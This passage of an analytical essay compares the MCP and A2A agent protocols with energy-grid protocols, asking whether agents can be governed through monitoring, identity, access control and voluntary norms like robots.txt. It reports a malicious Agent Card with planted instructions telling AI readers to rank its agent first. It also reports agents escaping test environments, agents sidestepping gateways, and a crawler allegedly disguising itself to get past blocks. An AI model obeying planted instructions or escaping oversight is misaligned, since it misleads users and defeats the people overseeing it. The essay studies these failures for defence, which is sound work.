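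2. Permission: if the server requires authorisation, it rejects requests without an access token and names the permissions the client needs. The resident approves them on a web page, and the client receives a token to send with every request.
3. Request: the language model chooses the tool and the client sends the call.
4. Result: the server returns the outcome, or first asks for something that is missing.

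The call could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_visit",
    "arguments": {
      "date": "2026-12-10",
      "reason": "Home battery does not charge"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "household-assistant",
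        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The last field tells the server that the client can show the resident a form. If the visit costs $90, the server can reply "input_required" and attach a form asking the resident to accept the fee. The client then repeats the call with the answer and a new id, and the server confirms the booking:

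```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Visit booked for 10 December, 09:00" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

### One task for another agent

A2A suits work whose steps the assistant doesn't know in advance. The resident might ask it to find out why the battery has stopped and have it repaired for less than $300. If the battery's manufacturer runs a service agent, the assistant can hand over the whole job. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes how this works in version 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026:

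1. Discovery: the assistant fetches the service agent's "Agent Card", a file at a fixed address on the manufacturer's website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
2. Permission: the assistant obtains the credentials that the card asks for, using an ordinary login standard outside A2A.
3. Request: the assistant sends a message, and the service agent normally opens a task with its own number.
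4. Result: the task moves through a fixed set of states until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Anything it produces, such as a diagnosis, comes back as an "artifact".

The request contains little more than text:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-1",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [
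        { "text": "Find out why battery B-204 has stopped charging and arrange a repair for less than $300." }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

If the service agent needs the date of purchase, it sets the task to "input required" and waits. The finished task could look like this:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7",
    "contextId": "ctx-2",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [{
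      "artifactId": "report-1",
      "parts": [{ "text": "Faulty fuse replaced. Cost: $180." }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The assistant can observe only the task's states and artifacts, not the service agent's model, tools or plan. A2A controls the order of moves much as the electronic fish market did, because cancelling a finished task or sending it another message produces an error. It also gives an agent a standard way to refuse work, which OpenADR 3 lacks. But the service agent itself reports that a task is "completed", and the battery might still not charge.

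### What the specifications require

| | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Servers check inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls; clients distrust a tool's safety labels unless they trust the server | A card has eight fields, including a name, a description and skills; servers answer illegal moves with errors |
| Recommended | A person can refuse any tool call; clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and keep a log | Clients verify a card's signature if it has one |
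| Optional | Authorisation; safety labels on tools | Authentication; signatures on cards |
| Left to the application | Whether a tool does what its description says; how the user gives consent | How the agent does the work; whether its card is truthful; the contract between the two organisations |

Two rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are hard to reconcile. Its *Tools* (2026) says servers MUST "implement proper access controls", but its *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation OPTIONAL. The maker of a server open to everyone could argue that open access was proper for its purpose.

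The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also does not strictly require user consent, so an assistant that books repairs without asking anyone can still conform to it. The overview of the previous version, *Specification* (2025), says applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page makes such words binding only when they are in capitals. The page also says that MCP cannot enforce these principles "at the protocol level". The July 2026 rules for tools recommend, with a SHOULD, that a person be able to refuse calls, but do not require it.

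Like general-purpose agents, energy agents act without approval, but their messages have a narrower range of effects. If a charging station wrongly receives a limit of 10 amperes, it charges a car slowly, whereas an MCP tool can do anything its maker has programmed, from reading the weather to deleting a database.

The protocols also differ in what happens when a request is repeated. If the connection breaks while an MCP server is working, the July version loses the request and the client has to send it again under a new number. If the server had already booked the visit, it might book a second one. TinyFish's blog post *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce protection against such repeats. Repeating an absolute power limit does not cause this problem, because a station that receives the same 10-ampere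 limit twice still obeys 10 amperes.

### Who governs the protocols

Both protocols began inside AI companies. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and Google announced A2A in April 2025. Two months later, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Since 17 August 2026 both have belonged to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation.

That foundation had 247 member organisations in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo had just joined as Gold members. The Linux Foundation describes the new members as financial institutions, software and technology companies, and research organisations. Consumers may therefore have as little say here as households have in the energy alliances, although anyone can bring an idea to an MCP working group.

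A group of Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals enter the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In November 2026, the project announced that it would release a new version every March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Features marked for removal stay in the protocol for at least twelve months. MCP published five versions in its first 21 months, whereas California's inverter profile went six years without an update. Frequent releases make MCP quicker to fix but harder to write into law, because a regulation that named one version could be out of date within six months.

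Neither protocol seems to have a certification scheme comparable to those for inverters or charging stations. The nearest equivalent is the MCP project's ranking of SDKs into tiers, established in 2025. The project's blog reports SDKs with a "100% conformance pass rate", but this covers the shared code, not the servers or agents that people build with it.

Agents also have no common identity scheme. An MCP access token shows what a client may do on a particular server, but the client's name is self-reported. A signature on an A2A card can show who published the card, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that this assurance exists only where agents choose to sign.

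No public authority appears to have made either protocol compulsory. The US standards institute, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work consisted of consultations on how to secure, identify and authorise agents. These may lead to standards, but they do not themselves set requirements that a laboratory could test a product against.

### How deployed servers follow the rules

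Servers generally follow MCP's rules on format. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the public registry and tried to start each one without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 completed the opening exchange. Another 150 failed, mostly because they never started, and 53 needed credentials. None of the 2,766 tools on the 195 working servers had a serious error in its description of inputs.

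Compliance was much lower for the optional safety labels, which show an agent whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. About 59% of the tools had none. Servers labelled either all their tools or none, so the choice seems to depend more on the developer's habits than on the danger of each tool. The sample covers only one kind of locally installed server, which made up about 30% of the registry.

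Passing a conformance test is weak evidence here as well that software follows the specification. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the official Python and TypeScript SDKs with the November 2025 specification. Both SDKs had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, but the researchers confirmed 13 places where the Python SDK failed to enforce a rule and 19 where the TypeScript SDK did. In one case, a field that should hold a number between 0 and 1 accepted 1,001. The official suite missed these gaps because it mainly sends valid messages, as do most of SunSpec's tests for inverters.

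A gap in an SDK can spread to everything built on it. Sun and colleagues sent two malformed web addresses to 32 public servers, run by companies including Google and Microsoft, and all 32 accepted both. The consequences were probably minor, since the addresses were only descriptive. Of the 21 servers that supported requests for data, 15 rejected a malformed identifier in such a request, which suggests that some developers add their own checks where errors matter more.

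Authentication is a more serious weakness. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet:

| How the server checks a client | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 41% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29% |
| OAuth, the login method that MCP specifies | 2,428 | 30% |

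Most of the unprotected servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. All 119 used a method of registering clients that the July 2026 version has since marked for removal, so newer servers may have fewer flaws.

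*Exposed by Design* (2026) examined a smaller group and found 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the server's computer without logging in. It also found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, which makes them much harder to re-inspect than an inverter installed on a roof.

Public evidence on A2A is more limited. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. The count excludes agents that companies use privately, and probably cards in older formats. Two reviewers judged 282 of the cards harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included instructions for any AI looking for a cryptocurrency agent, which said that the card's own agent "should be the top recommendation".

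That card met the format rules, and a signature would not have made its claim true. Language models can screen cards for such tricks, but results vary widely between models. GPT-5.5 caught 89% of the 28 problem cards and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the harmless cards, too many for an assistant that has to choose agents without help.

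### The two families under four conditions

The four conditions for effective sanctions show where the two families differ:

| Condition | Energy protocols | MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|
| The parties can describe the action | Mostly: power, price and time have units, though OpenADR 3 leaves some terms open | Partly: the form of a message is fixed, but free text carries much of the meaning |
| Somebody can observe compliance | Yes for limits, with a meter; no for baselines | Seldom: logs record calls and task states, but the agent doing the work usually reports the outcome |
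| Somebody can identify the agent | Well under CSIP; poorly in many OCPP systems | Poorly in public use: authentication and signatures are optional |
| Somebody can impose a cost | Often: a utility can refuse a connection and a regulator can fine a company | Sometimes: a server's owner can refuse access, but nobody has authority over agents in general |

Neither family of protocols meets all four conditions everywhere. They differ most in observation and authority. A household has one main connection to the grid, with a meter on it and a company that controls it. An AI agent may have hundreds of connections to services with different owners, and no instrument measures the total effect of its actions.

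### The case for applying the energy model

Energy protocols have coordinated equipment from competing manufacturers without giving anyone access to the equipment's internal software. During South Australia's February 2024 emergency, most of the correctly installed sites that the network company could assess complied with its export limit. The company needed a common message, a list of sites, and the sites' meters, but not knowledge of how each inverter determined its response.

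A2A also assumes that an agent's internal workings may be hidden from other agents. Its specification is for "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems". This assumption is realistic because companies will not show competitors their models, and even a model's maker cannot fully explain the model's choices.

Companies also have a commercial reason to adopt common protocols. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that such protocols could spare businesses from building a separate connection for each pair of products. Dutch network operators wrote OCPP for the same reason. A norm that comes with a useful product can spread without anyone checking compliance, at least where it is easy to follow.

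Recent changes to MCP make enforcement easier too. Under the November 2025 version, a server had to remember a session to know who was calling. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, companies therefore had no straightforward way to decide whether a particular agent could make a particular call for a particular user. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, and requests to servers reached over the web include the tool's name in a header. A company can put a gateway in front of its servers that blocks the "delete_records" tool for every agent except one, which is a form of regimentation.

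### The case against

The first difficulty is that general-purpose agents can take an open-ended range of actions. An energy protocol can list nearly every useful instruction for a charging station, because a station mainly supplies, limits and measures current. Nobody could write such a list for an assistant that books repairs, negotiates refunds and writes software. MCP and A2A instead let each developer describe tools and skills in ordinary language. This makes them flexible, but it leaves the rules for those actions outside the protocol. If the resident asks for a repair "for less than $300", neither protocol determines whether this includes tax, or whether the service agent may spend $290 on a diagnosis alone.

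Most outcomes of a general-purpose agent's work cannot be metered. A meter can show that a charger exceeded its limit, but no instrument can measure whether legal advice was sound or a supplier was the best available. Even a complete log of messages would show only that the agent gave the advice, not whether it served the client. Energy protocols already have a simpler version of this problem with baselines, where the dispute is over a single number, the electricity a customer would have used if it had not been asked to change its consumption.

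The third objection, and the most serious for safety, is that a protocol governs only what passes through it. An agent that can run commands on a computer can reach a website or a database directly, without making an MCP call that a gateway could check. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems. A home battery's software has fewer ways around the rules, but an inverter can still ignore a limit it has acknowledged. Unlike a general-purpose agent's actions, however, the home's electricity exports pass through a meter, which measures them whether or not the software followed the protocol.

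### Narrow protocols and control of access

One option is to write narrow protocols for particular kinds of work instead of one set of rules for everything an agent might do. A protocol for home repairs could have fields for the maximum price including tax, the deadline and the proof of completion. For the battery repair, the proof could be a reading from the battery's own meter showing 5 kilowatt-hours of charge within a week of the visit. The resident's assistant and the manufacturer's agent could then agree on whether the job was done, without having to trust each other's reports.

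MCP has begun to allow for this through extensions, which add rules for a specific purpose. In November 2026 its developers published a draft extension for transferring files. A server can state which file types it accepts and the maximum size, and the application gets the user's approval before the client sends anything. These terms are definite enough for software to check. If no user is present, however, the draft leaves the hardest question, whether to send the file, to the "agent policy", which is outside the protocol.

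Narrow protocols would work best where an independent party already records the result, such as a bank that confirms a payment or a courier that scans a parcel. They are less useful for research, advice or management, where people disagree about what a good result is. They also take a lot of work, as Sacramento's guide to OpenADR shows, and a general-purpose agent would need many of them. An agent could follow every protocol and still cause harm by combining permitted actions, for example by reading customer records under one protocol and posting them online under another.

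Controlling access to resources answers more of the objection that agents can bypass the protocol. The owner of a database, bank account or power switch can refuse every request that lacks the right permission, whichever protocol the agent uses. As with the French off-peak relays, the check has to happen at the resource itself. A gateway that inspects MCP calls is of little use if the database also accepts a password the agent can find in a file.

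Access control depends on each owner to set it up, and 41% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found did not check the caller at all. It also does not distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones, so an assistant with permission to spend $300 on repairs can waste all of it within the rules. Access control is therefore better for limiting the size of possible harm than for specifying what an agent should achieve.

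### A voluntary norm in practice: robots.txt

The web has a long-running test of whether automated software obeys a rule that nobody enforces. Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. Two lines are enough to ask one crawler to stay away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: ExampleAIBot
Disallow: /
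```

The robots.txt file does not block crawlers, and its internet standard, RFC 9309 (2022), states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. For many years the main crawlers reading the file belonged to search engines, which had good reason to comply because websites wanted the visitors they sent. AI companies have less incentive to comply, since their crawlers may collect text for training or for answers that people read without visiting the website.

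Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, tested compliance on their own university's websites. They changed the robots.txt file several times over 40 days and observed 130 crawlers that identified themselves. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely read the file. The study covers only one institution, but its results match what theory would predict for a norm without sanctions, which is that agents follow it when they give up little by doing so.

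A dispute in August 2025 shows why identity matters. Cloudflare, which protects websites and sells tools for blocking crawlers, set up new sites whose robots.txt files barred all crawlers. It asked the AI search service Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's named crawler, it received other requests disguised as traffic from an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity rejected the accusation and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with somebody else's. In the same tests, OpenAI's crawler stopped crawling after reading robots.txt.

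The norm still has some value because some companies comply, perhaps to protect their reputation or avoid lawsuits. Its vocabulary is clear and a site can detect many violations in its own logs, so it largely meets the first two conditions. It fails on identity, since a crawler can use any name, and the file provides no penalty. Cloudflare responded by removing Perplexity from its list of verified crawlers and blocking the traffic it attributed to the company. This turned a request into access control, but a crawler that looks exactly like a person using a browser can still get through unless the site requires a login.
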